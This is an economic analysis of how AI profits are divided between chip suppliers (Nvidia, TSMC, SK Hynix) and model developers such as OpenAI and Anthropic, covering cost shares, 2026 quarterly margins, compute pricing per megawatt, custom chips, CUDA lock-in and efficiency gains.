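In the example, chips are the model companies' only cost. Most suppliers further up the chain account for much less of the final cost. If one unit of a product costs *C* to make and needs a quantity *xᵢ* of some input at a price *pᵢ*, the input's share of the cost is

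θᵢ = *pᵢxᵢ*/*C*

The rule that Akimitsu uses, that a small price rise adds to the cost in proportion to this share, is then

∂ln *C*/∂ln *pᵢ* = θᵢ

Suppose each chip in the example contains a metal worth 0.10, half a percent of the chip's cost of 20. If the price of the metal doubles, the chip costs 20.10 to make. With perfect copies of the model, the chip seller's profit then falls from 1,600 to 1,596. If the metal stops arriving, the profit falls to zero. The metal's seller therefore gains only about 4 by doubling the price, but can cost its customer 1,600 by refusing to sell.

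The same is true of some very expensive equipment. Dylan Patel estimates that the ASML EUV machines needed to make a data centre's chips within a year cost 2.4 percent as much as the data centre, and they can print chips for other customers in later years. Even if ASML doubled its prices, the data centre would cost at most 2.4 percent more, but nobody could make its chips without the machines.

The formula applies only to small changes, because an input's share of the cost grows as its price rises. If the metal had no possible substitute, its seller could charge about 40 instead of 0.10 and earn roughly 800, as in the case of two monopolies. Real gallium producers cannot do this for long, since other countries could recover gallium from the alumina they already refine. Setting this up would take years, so a sudden refusal to sell can do a lot of damage in the meantime, but a permanently high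 price would make it profitable to build the plants that end the monopoly.

### The personal computer

The history of the personal computer seems to contradict the argument about chips and models, because copyable software made more money than most of the hardware. IBM built its 1981 PC from standard parts and published how they fitted together so that other companies would make compatible equipment. It licensed the operating system from Microsoft, which was careful to keep the licence non-exclusive. When other companies used IBM's documentation to clone the PC, Microsoft could sell them the operating system too. Competition made PCs cheaper, more people bought them, and most of those machines needed Microsoft's software.

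Anyone with a disk drive could copy that software, but doing so was usually illegal, and a company that wanted to sell a lawful alternative had to persuade people to change programs. Spolsky gives the example of StarOffice, which was free but could not easily displace Microsoft Office because switching took time and effort. He did not even want to change web browsers, because a keyboard shortcut he was used to worked differently in the new one. By contrast, he could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and it would work immediately.

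This kind of lock-in has the same effect as a worse copy in the worked example. If switching costs a user 10, the owner of the original can charge 10 more than its rivals even if their product is just as good. Switching often becomes harder over time as people save more files and form habits, whereas a lead in quality shrinks as rivals catch up.

Not all PC hardware became a commodity, either. Many companies could assemble a PC, but few could make its processor, and Teece noted in 2018 that Intel still led that market more than 30 years after inventing the microprocessor. An advanced accelerator is more like Intel's processor than like the PC around it. The PC industry therefore resembles the example with two monopolies more than a simple victory of software over hardware.

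Teece's theory explains why the owner of a bottleneck profits, but it is much harder to tell in advance what the bottleneck will be. In the 1980s, Teece presented IBM as the great success of the PC business, pointing to its reputation and to the 3,000 or more hardware and software products available for its machine by mid-1983. He knew that clones were taking some of IBM's sales but thought IBM must still have earned an attractive return. IBM later sold its PC business to Lenovo.

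Models currently have much less lock-in than Windows did, at least for simple uses. Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to change this by selling finished products. Makers of business software have kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades, largely because customers find it hard to leave. An AI product can also become hard to leave if it stores a company's past conversations, documents and ways of working. Anthropic's Claude Tag, released in June 2026, is meant to work with teams almost like an employee. It could pick up knowledge that nobody has written down and that a replacement would lack.

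Narayanan and Kapur criticise Garicano and Saa-Requejo for assuming that developers will go on selling only models. This is a good objection, but developers that sell other products may still fail to lock customers in. Much of their customers' data is in older systems from companies such as Salesforce and SAP. Before signing a contract, large customers can demand the right to move their data, and Microsoft and Google can add AI to software that businesses already use. The GPT Store, OpenAI's attempt to build a marketplace around ChatGPT, created little lock-in.

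### When the argument holds

Profit moves from model developers to chipmakers only under certain conditions:

- Copies are good enough, and switching is easy enough, that few customers will pay much extra for the original.
- Imitators can get chips. A free model does little to lower prices if the leading developers have already reserved the capacity needed to run it.
- Few companies sell suitable chips, and they do not compete hard with one another.
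- Those companies charge what their chips are worth, rather than selling them for less and rationing them.
- No other scarce complement, such as electricity or skilled organisations, takes the profit instead.
- Developers cannot make their own chips or get control of someone else's. Teece advises inventors whose work is easy to copy to buy or build the scarce asset if they can.

A chip shortage lets chipmakers raise prices, but it also protects the leading developers from competition by making it harder for imitators to get chips. Developers with guaranteed supplies may profit from a shortage, especially if chipmakers don't raise prices.

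A supplier can have leverage without meeting all of these conditions. It has leverage whenever its customers cannot replace its product in time, even if it earns very little from that product. A chip company that charges less than its customers would pay also has to decide who gets the chips, so it can have a lot of influence over developers while leaving them most of the profit.

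## Who has earned the profits so far?

Chip companies have earned nearly all the profit so far. In their latest quarters, Nvidia, TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix together made about $168 billion in operating profit. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion over roughly the same period. Anthropic had told investors to expect its first operating profit, about $0.6 billion, for the previous quarter. But at least one model developer now seems to earn a lot on each answer it sells, and analysts and economists disagree about whether this will last.

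### The latest results

Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the cost of making the chips or running the model. Operating profit also subtracts spending on research, marketing and administration. Net profit also accounts for taxes, interest and any gains or losses on investments.

Nvidia published its results for the quarter to 25 October 2026 in November. TSMC's revenue comes from Nordqvist (2026), *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*; its margins from 박 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*; and its net profit in dollars from Times of Oman (2026), *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion*. SK hynix (2026) reported in won. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, converts its operating profit to dollars, and the table uses the same exchange rate for SK hynix's other figures.

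OpenAI's figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). An "adjusted" loss leaves out some expenses. Anthropic's revenue and profit come from a forecast that Garicano and Saa-Requejo quote, and its gross margin is an estimate from SemiAnalysis.

| Company | Quarter in 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Gross margin | Operating profit ($bn) | Operating margin | Net profit ($bn) |
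|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | to 25 October | 115.8 | 74.8% | 77.5 | 67% | 65.3 |
| TSMC | July–September | 46.7 | 66.4% | 27.4 | 59% | 23.9 |
| SK Hynix | July–September | 78.8 | – | 62.8 | 80% | 30.0 |
| OpenAI | July–September | 10 | – | −10.9 (adjusted) | −109% | – |
| Anthropic | April–June (forecast) | 10.9 | over 70% | 0.56 | 5% | – |

SK Hynix has the highest operating margin, although memory is the least concentrated of the three hardware markets. Market concentration is therefore a poor guide to who earns the most per dollar of sales, at least during a shortage.

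Operating profit is a better measure of SK Hynix's earnings here than net profit. Net profit fell 58 percent from the second quarter, according to Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand*, even though operating profit reached a record. A 58 percent fall to 39.8 trillion won implies a second-quarter net profit of about 95 trillion won, more than SK Hynix has ever earned from its operations in a quarter. Gains from outside its ordinary business must have inflated the second-quarter figure.

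Samsung may have earned more than any company in the table. *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung made a preliminary operating profit of 107.4 trillion won in the third quarter, about $81 billion at the same exchange rate. But Samsung also sells phones and other products, so this total does not show how much it earned from AI.

Not all of the chip companies' profits come from AI either. Nvidia's data-centre business brought in 93 percent of its revenue, but TSMC also makes iPhone processors, and SK Hynix sells memory for ordinary servers.

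Timing also makes the profit gap between chips and models look larger than it is. Nvidia counts the full price of a chip as revenue at the time of sale, whereas the buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip. If a cloud company buys $50 billion of chips to use for five years, Nvidia records $50 billion of revenue in the first year and the cloud company records a cost of $10 billion. While spending on data centres is growing, chip sellers therefore report profits well before anyone knows whether the chips will earn back their cost.

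Much of the money spent on AI chips comes from investment, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $21 billion is a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales. If investors lost confidence, chip sales could fall quickly, but developers could keep using the chips already installed.

### Losing money with a high gross margin

A model developer can earn a 70 percent margin on answering customers and still lose money, because it uses most of its compute for research and training. Dylan Patel said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that about 50 percent of a developer's compute goes to research, 10 percent to training the models it releases and 40 percent to answering customers.

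If *R* is revenue and *m* the gross margin, answering customers costs (1 − *m*)*R*. If that work uses a share *s* of all the developer's compute, and compute is the only cost of answering, then

total spending on compute = (1 − *m*)*R*/*s*

This is less than revenue only when *m* is greater than 1 − *s*. A developer that uses 40 percent of its compute for customers needs a gross margin above 60 percent to pay for its compute, before salaries. With a margin of 38 percent, it would spend $1.55 on compute for every dollar of revenue, compared with 75 cents at a margin of 70 percent.

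Anthropic's forecast for the second quarter roughly fits this calculation. 25% of $10.9 billion is $2.7 billion, so an operating profit of $0.56 billion would leave about $2.2 billion for salaries, sales and everything else. However, Garicano and Saa-Requejo repeat a warning from the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's accounting methods were unclear. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic expected to return to losses later in the year.

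OpenAI spent about $20.9 billion in the third quarter and took in $10 billion in revenue. If its gross margin was 70 percent, serving customers cost $3 billion and everything else cost about $17.9 billion. Dylan Patel had thought OpenAI might start making a profit that quarter, so even well-informed outside estimates can be quite uncertain.

A developer can lose money every year even if each of its models is a good investment. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that frontier training costs have grown roughly 2.4-fold each year since 2016. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 billion above its running costs the following year. That same year, the company spends $2.4 billion training the successor, so it loses $0.4 billion. If the successor also earns twice what it cost, it brings in $4.8 billion in the third year. The next model costs $5.76 billion, so the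 loss grows to $0.96 billion. The losses end if costs grow slowly enough or each model earns a high enough return.

The final training run is a small part of research spending. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months to pre-train Mythos, when it had several gigawatts in total. Most of the rest went to testing ideas. A developer could cut much of this spending and report a profit, but it would risk losing the lead that lets it charge high prices.

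Dylan Patel expects developers to use a growing share of their compute for research. If only 30 percent were left for serving customers, developers would need a gross margin of 70 percent to pay for all their compute. A loss may therefore mean that a developer is investing heavily in research, that it can't charge enough for its answers, or both.

### How profits reached the models

From 2023 to 2025, hardware companies took almost all the profit from AI. Nishball and colleagues date the start of the AI stock market boom to May 2023, when Nvidia's share price rose 25 percent after the company reported unexpectedly strong results. In 2024 investors turned to electricity, and shares in the power company Vistra rose 265 percent. In 2025 they turned to memory and storage, and shares in Micron and three other companies each rose more than 200 percent. Share prices reflect hopes for future profits,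 so they are only indirect evidence of who was earning money.

Model developers, meanwhile, sold many of their answers at a loss. According to Dylan Patel, when OpenAI ran GPT-4 on Nvidia's older Hopper chips, it earned less from customers than it paid for the compute. Venture capital covered the difference, so investors in model developers were in effect funding Nvidia's profits. Among hardware companies, memory makers still earned nothing from AI memory in 2023, even though accelerators could not work without it.

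Nishball and colleagues argued in a May 2026 article for SemiAnalysis that this had changed. They dated the shift to December 2025, when AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing a program, began to work well. In the first four months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $44 billion. Its gross margin on running models rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent.

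Anthropic's margin grew even though it cut its prices. In November 2025 it charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, a third of what it had charged for earlier Opus models. But its models had become much cheaper to run, thanks to better software and newer chips. Customers were also moving from Sonnet, Anthropic's cheaper model, to Opus, so the average price they paid per token rose.

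Nishball and colleagues present evidence that model developers began to profit from their models' answers, and that Anthropic did so very quickly. But their claim that "the AI labs are capturing all the value now" goes too far, because it is hard to reconcile with the chip companies' third-quarter profits.

The 38 and 70 percent figures are SemiAnalysis's own estimates. The firm sells research and financial models to investors, who pay for early news of where profits are moving, so it has an interest in finding dramatic shifts. It also uses Claude heavily, and its spending on it has reached an annual rate of $10.95 million. Neither fact makes the estimates wrong, and Anthropic's forecast of a profit supports the direction of the change. But the estimates are not independent of the interview with Dylan Patel that supplies much of the other evidence, because Patel founded SemiAnalysis and co-wrote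 the article.

### Will competition bring the margin down?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that people would pay a great deal to keep a frontier model, but expect competition to leave most of the new value with users. They point out that MiniMax M2.5 costs $1.15 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 costs $25.

Prices for output tokens exaggerate what an agent costs, because agents read far more than they write. At SemiAnalysis, Claude Code read about 300 tokens for each one it produced. More than 90 percent of what it read was text it had seen before, for which Anthropic charges only $0.50 per million tokens. With 270 repeated tokens, 30 new ones and one token of output, the average price per million tokens is

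(270 × $0.50 + 30 × $5 + 1 × $25) ÷ 301 ≈ $1.03

Nishball and colleagues calculate an average cost of $0.99 per million tokens for Opus 4.7. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 costs $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. If Moonshot also discounted repeated text by 90 percent, the same work would cost about $0.19 per million tokens, roughly a fifth as much.

A fivefold price difference may not matter to someone who closely supervises an agent. If a job uses five million tokens, Kimi saves about $4. An employer pays more than that for a few minutes of a programmer's time, so a slightly better model easily makes up the difference.

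The saving matters much more to a company that uses AI heavily. SemiAnalysis spends about 30 percent as much on tokens as on its employees, so cutting its token bill by four fifths would save it about 24 percent of its payroll. As more companies reach this level of use, they will have a stronger reason to try cheaper models, at least for simpler tasks.

Customers' behaviour so far supports Nishball and colleagues. They report that companies gladly pay six times the normal price for a faster version of Opus, and that Anthropic announced Mythos at five times the price of Opus. They add that no developer has enough compute to serve the whole market. A developer with a good model can therefore raise its price without losing all its customers to rivals, which have little spare capacity. This argument holds only if the shortage lasts and developers keep releasing their best models.

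The second condition has already become harder to meet. Dylan Patel notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models over safety concerns. If the leaders sell older models while followers keep improving theirs, customers will have less reason to pay extra for the leaders' models.

### What a megawatt costs and earns

A model developer's margin also depends on what it pays for compute. Dylan Patel estimates that compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million in revenue from a megawatt used to serve customers, which at those costs would give it a gross margin of 70 to 80 percent.

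Some owners of compute have started to charge much more. SpaceX built data centres before it had customers, and then rented capacity to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. Dylan Patel thinks SpaceX could recover its investment within a year at the higher price. The table shows how such prices would affect a developer that earns $50 million from each megawatt it uses to serve customers, but uses only 40 percent of its compute that way. Averaged over all its compute, the developer earns $20 million per megawatt.

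| Yearly cost per megawatt | Gross margin on answers | Left per megawatt after paying for all compute |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 80% | $10 million |
| $15 million | 70% | $5 million |
| $25 million | 50% | −$5 million |
| $40 million | 20% | −$20 million |

If Anthropic had to pay $25 million per megawatt for all its compute, it could no longer fund its research from revenue, even if the price of its answers did not fall. But few data-centre owners can charge that much, because most must sign a customer before lenders will finance construction, which gives the customer more bargaining power. Dylan Patel expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027.

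The revenue figure is also uncertain. In the same conversation, Dylan Patel said developers were earning $30 million to $40 million per megawatt, and Anthropic more than $60 million. At $35 million, a developer that used 40 percent of its compute to serve customers would average $14 million per megawatt across all its compute, roughly enough to cover its compute costs.

Part of what Anthropic earns comes from the compute shortage and would go to anyone who had compute. Dylan Patel describes how a company can rent a rack of Nvidia chips, download the Kimi weights and sell access for more than the chips cost. Suppose compute costs $13 million per megawatt and such a company has revenue of $20 million per megawatt. The shortage then accounts for $7 million of the $37 million that Anthropic keeps from $50 million of revenue after paying for compute, and the other $30 million comes from having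 a model that customers prefer. The shortage would account for more of the $37 million if the open-weight model brought in more revenue.

Competition to rent out open-weight models would normally lower the price of the models' answers, but when compute is scarce it can raise the price of compute instead. Nishball and colleagues found that one-year rental contracts for Nvidia's old H100 chips cost 40 percent more in May 2026 than at their low point in October 2025. That increase went to the chips' owners, mostly cloud companies, because Nvidia had already sold the chips.

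### Why memory makers raised their prices and Nvidia and TSMC held back

Memory prices rose about sixfold in the year to May 2026, and the increase went to profits. SK Hynix's third-quarter revenue rose 328 percent from a year earlier and its operating profit rose 632 percent, which implies that its operating margin rose from about 47 percent to 80 percent. According to Nam, long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. The company benefits from predicting a long shortage, because customers who fear one will sign longer contracts. The co-chief executive of SMIC expects supply to catch up in 2028.

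Nvidia, by contrast, barely raised the price per watt of its new Rubin systems. Nishball and colleagues estimate how much it gave up by comparing two rental prices. A cloud company would need to charge about $4.92 an hour for each Rubin chip to earn its usual return of 15.6 percent a year. Customers were paying $0.70 an hour on the older GB300 for each quadrillion operations per second, and a Rubin chip can do about 17.5 quadrillion. At the old rate, a Rubin chip would rent for

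17.5 × $0.70 = $12.25 an hour

The difference of $7.33 an hour comes to about $64,000 a year for each chip, which cloud companies, model developers and users can divide among themselves. This estimate is generous, because the arrival of many Rubin chips would push down the price of older ones. Nishball and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that Nvidia could charge about 40 percent more per server and still offer its customers cheaper computing than before.

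#### Antitrust caution

Nvidia may be showing restraint because it fears competition regulators, who already watch it closely. Nishball and colleagues found that Nvidia charges customers similar prices for its processors but not for its networking equipment. Smaller cloud companies can pay twice as much as the largest ones for the same network switch. Higher networking prices raise the total cost of a data centre by only about 10 percent, so they attract less attention than a higher processor price would.

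Nvidia could also charge more for the memory in Rubin systems, which comes in removable modules that it can price separately. If a gigabyte costs Nvidia $10 and it wants a 60 percent margin, it would charge $25. Nishball and colleagues note that raising the price of memory would worry antitrust authorities less than raising the price of the processor.

But the large cloud companies may pay less for switches because they have engineers who can build networks from cheaper parts. And an operating margin of 67 percent is conspicuous. A company that sells below the market price also has to choose who gets its chips, and regulators may object to that too.

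#### Building the market

Garicano and Saa-Requejo's explanation, that low prices help the market grow, would make sense if Nvidia and TSMC had chips to spare. In a shortage, customers already buy everything the factories can make, so a lower price only changes who gets the chips and who keeps the profit.

A better version of this argument is that low prices discourage customers from leaving. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are all developing their own chips, and a sharp price rise would give them more reason to hurry. Low prices also keep smaller cloud companies in business, so Nvidia depends less on a few large customers that compete with it.

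TSMC has a long record of similar restraint. Even when its factories were full, it usually charged less than it could have, and in return it tries to protect its profits when demand falls. One reason for restraint was that phone makers and others bought most of its 3-nanometre wafers, and a price based on the value of AI would have hurt them badly. That reason is quickly disappearing. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI accelerators used 9 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre production in 2025 and would use 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027.

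Nvidia might even welcome a higher price from TSMC. In 2024 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that TSMC should charge more. Nishball and colleagues think he meant it, because Nvidia can afford expensive wafers more easily than its competitors.

#### Misjudgement

Nishball and colleagues lean towards the view that Nvidia made a mistake. They argue that Nvidia expected customers to keep paying less for each unit of computing and underestimated how much AI agents would increase demand. Nvidia could plausibly have been slow to react in early 2026, because the demand had appeared within a few months.

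Later events make a simple mistake less likely in Nvidia's case. In August, server makers told some of Nvidia's largest customers that systems with Nvidia chips would in many cases cost over 15 percent more from early 2027 because of the cost of memory (Fortune, *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, 2026). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) also links Nvidia's revised pricing for its next financial year to rising costs.

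Memory costs are already reducing Nvidia's margin. The company expects a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent this quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It told investors in August that higher prices and new products should bring the margin back to 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028 (TMTPost, *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*).

A lower margin does not necessarily mean less profit per chip. If Nvidia sells a chip for $100 that costs $25 to make, it earns $75. If memory then adds $5 to the cost and Nvidia raises its price by the same amount, it still earns $75, but its margin falls to 71.4 percent. If it could instead raise the price by $15 and keep a margin of 72.5 percent, it would earn about $83. The reported increase applies to whole servers, which include parts from other companies, so Nvidia's share of it is unclear.

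Nvidia therefore seems willing to raise prices when it can point to higher costs, but has not tried to charge all that its chips are worth. Caution about regulators and customers explains this restraint better than ignorance of demand does. The most convincing explanation for TSMC's restraint is its long-standing policy of keeping customers loyal. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a recent fall in TSMC's gross margin to the new 2-nanometre process, so TSMC can now also cite a rising cost if it wants to charge more.

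Memory makers had less reason to hold prices down. Three companies sell similar products, and a customer that cannot get enough from one will bid for supplies from another. Fortune treats Nvidia's inability to absorb the price increase as a sign of how much leverage the memory makers have gained. Their advantage could disappear faster than Nvidia's, because memory prices that rise quickly in a shortage can fall just as quickly when new factories open.

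### What users keep

Dylan Patel disagrees with Garicano and Saa-Requejo about who will profit from selling AI, but all three agree that most of its value goes to the people who use it. Patel's examples are Meta, which at one point reportedly accounted for as much as 10 percent of Anthropic's business, and the trading firm Jane Street. He thinks both make far more from using AI than Anthropic makes by selling it to them. He sees little evidence so far that companies building applications on models have kept much of the value.

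Nobody has measured the users' share directly, but Nishball and colleagues say they would pay $150 per million input tokens for a fast version of Mythos, at a time when the ordinary version cost $25. If they could buy the fast version for $25, they would keep five sixths of its value to them. They are unusually enthusiastic customers, though, and someone barely willing to pay the current price gains almost nothing.

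Some of these gains also come at other people's expense. When a trading firm uses a better model to spot a mispriced share before its rivals do, much of its extra profit would otherwise have gone to those rivals. Most organisations have not yet made large gains. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite the Stanford AI Index 2026, which found that AI agents accounted for less than 10 percent of activity in nearly every business function.

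## Can model developers reduce their dependence on chip suppliers?

A developer that rents Nvidia accelerators from Microsoft depends on Microsoft for the data centre, on Nvidia for the chip's design and software, on TSMC for manufacturing, and on SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron for memory. Developers have several ways to stop relying on one of these companies, but they usually still depend on the others.

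### Custom chips

Google has gone furthest in replacing suppliers' chips with its own. It has run its TPUs in its data centres since 2015 and trained Gemini 3 on them, so a leading developer can manage without Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) calls the TPU programme the most mature among the big cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that, because of its TPUs, Google had more AI compute at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. The ranking is approximate because it compares chips by arithmetic speed and ignores differences in memory and software.

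In October 2025 Amazon announced that a group of data centres built for Anthropic was using nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium chips. Anthropic is also buying TPUs from Google, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. These deals make Anthropic less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on Google, which sells competing models.

OpenAI designed a chip called Jalapeño with Broadcom, unveiled it in June and plans several generations (OpenAI, 2026). SemiAnalysis then tested it in OpenAI's laboratory and reported in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) that it produced more tokens per unit of electricity than any Nvidia, AMD or Google chip the firm had been able to test. It also beat the published results for Nvidia's newer Rubin, at about the same cost per token.

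OpenAI supplied the figures, although the testers watched some of the runs. The tests used single requests, which are easier to handle than an AI agent's long sessions, and the models were not the newest. However, Jalapeño was at a disadvantage because it was not yet using speculative decoding, which the Rubin results included. In this technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them, which Shan and colleagues say cuts the cost per token three- to fivefold.

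Jalapeño will not replace many Nvidia chips soon. OpenAI expects to have only a limited number of systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expect most of the production late in 2027, when Nvidia will have been selling Rubin for more than a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft will probably buy 40 percent of the chips, leaving fewer for OpenAI.

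OpenAI also designed the chip to run models, not train them, so Axios concludes that the company still depends heavily on Nvidia. This limit may matter less than it seems, because reasoning models learn by attempting many problems, and each attempt requires running the model. Dylan Patel expects most of a developer's compute to go to this kind of work, and a chip like Jalapeño could do some of it.

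#### When a custom chip pays

The main saving from custom chips comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to manufacture and Nvidia sells it for $40,000. If Broadcom charges $20,000 for a comparable custom chip, the developer saves $20,000 on each one. A design programme that costs $1 billion pays for itself after 50,000 chips. A developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips can risk that investment, but a small one cannot. Even large companies can fail. Shan and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft have worked on chips for much longer than OpenAI without establishing successful programmes.

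A custom chip can save a developer money even if the developer keeps buying from Nvidia. In the earlier example with one chip seller and one model owner, the chip cost 20 to make and sold for 60. If the model owner could get its own chips for 35, the seller could charge no more than that. The model owner's profit would rise from 400 to about 1,056, and the chip seller's would fall from 800 to about 488.

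But the threat works only if the developer can find someone to manufacture its chips. Almost all the serious alternatives to Nvidia come from the same foundry and use the same type of memory:

| Accelerator | Designer | Manufacturing | Memory | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | Nvidia | TSMC, 3 nm | HBM4 | Training and running models |
| MI455X | AMD | TSMC, 2 nm | HBM4 | Training and running models |
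| TPU v7 | Google | TSMC, 3 nm | HBM3E | Training and running models |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | TSMC, 3 nm | HBM3E | Training and running models |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI and Broadcom | TSMC, 3 nm | HBM4 | Running models |

Nvidia secured a disproportionate share of TSMC's advanced wafers, according to Nishball and colleagues, and shortages also limit the supply of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A customer like Anthropic therefore has to buy some Nvidia chips even if it would prefer others. So far, custom chips have reduced developers' dependence on Nvidia much more than their dependence on TSMC.

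Switching chip suppliers can even increase a developer's need for scarce memory. AMD's MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 288 for the Nvidia and Google chips (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026, *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*). Developers that leave Nvidia also tend to end up relying on Broadcom, which helps design chips for Google and OpenAI. Each rack of AMD's new system needs 12 switches and more than 550 signal-boosting chips from Broadcom, and AMD has no other supplier for switches that fast.

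#### A second foundry

Samsung is the most likely route for model developers to reduce their dependence on TSMC. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head in South Korea said in September 2026 that the two companies were working on "joint production and research" for OpenAI's next chips. He gave no details, and Samsung would not confirm it. Constantin's *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also discussed a chip with Samsung but had not committed to a design by July. In August, Anthropic was still building its design team in response to the processor shortage, according to Wang's *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (2026).

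Samsung's foundry is running out of advanced capacity, according to *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry that is running out* (Hsiao, 2026). Samsung also makes high-bandwidth memory, so a developer that moved its chip production there could end up buying its processors and much of its memory from one company.

### Leaving Nvidia's software

Nvidia's customers depend on its software as well as its chips. CUDA, which Nvidia has developed over two decades, is the software layer that lets programmers build AI on its hardware, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*. CUDA includes ready-made code and debugging tools.

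Kernels are the hardest part to replace. A kernel is a small program for one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. It divides the work among the parts of the chip and fetches each number from memory just before the chip needs it. Programmers tune kernels to a particular chip, so a company that changes suppliers has to rewrite many of them, and a poor kernel can leave a fast chip idle much of the time. Microsoft bought AMD's 2023 accelerator but skipped the next two, partly because of poor software. It has now decided to buy the MI455X.

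AI is making it much easier to adapt software to another supplier's chips. Shan and colleagues report that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude to get the company's internal software running on AMD chips over a weekend. Anthropic plans to install two gigawatts of those chips.

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a harder test because the chip had no existing software. When SemiAnalysis asked to test it on DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI had no kernel for the unusual method R1 uses to look back over earlier text. Its programming agent Codex wrote one without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. Some of the chip's kernels run to about 3,000 lines. The team also went from running a model on eight chips to 32 within eight days. Shan and colleagues conclude that CUDA's protection of Nvidia is "potentially dead".

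Tests on other chips suggest that conclusion is premature for most customers. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* compares Nvidia and AMD chips running a Chinese open-weight model with the same open-source software. When each user received 150 tokens a second, Nvidia's chips were up to five times cheaper per token. But SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* finds that AMD's chips running AMD's own software beat Nvidia's GB300 at some speeds.

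How well a chip runs a model depends in large part on how much work engineers have put into that combination. Even Nvidia's Hopper chips run Kimi K3 badly, because nobody has written the right kernels for them. OpenAI and Anthropic can put engineers and thousands of agents to work on a new chip, while a small company has to use whatever open-source software exists.

Writing kernels with AI also requires chips, because each agent has to run its code to see whether it works, and one engineer can direct dozens of agents. Nvidia has more than ten times as many accelerators for its own programmers as AMD does, and Shan and colleagues consider this one of the main risks to AMD's progress. Nvidia can also use agents to improve CUDA, so the gap may not close even if programming gets easier.

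AI-written kernels have already removed much of the largest developers' dependence on CUDA, so Nvidia has to compete for their business on price and performance. TSMC also makes most of the competing chips.

### Using less compute for each task

Making models more efficient is the only approach that reduces a developer's need for every supplier at once. Halving the compute a model needs per answer halves the number of chips it needs, whoever designed or manufactured them. In January 2025, many investors suddenly decided that more efficient models would be bad for Nvidia.

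DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January. Its paper on V3, the model it built R1 from, put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, based on renting Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. If a leading model cost so little to train, developers might not need the huge data centres they were planning. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock market history.

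Nvidia's shares regained almost 9 percent the next day. By July 2025 the company was worth more than $4 trillion, well above its value before the fall.

Investors had read too much into the $5.6 million figure, which left out DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, but they were right that training was becoming much more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if training a model took 36,000 chips, training an equally capable one two years later would take 1,000.

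In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation the models took to train.

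An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, then

10²⁶ operations ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

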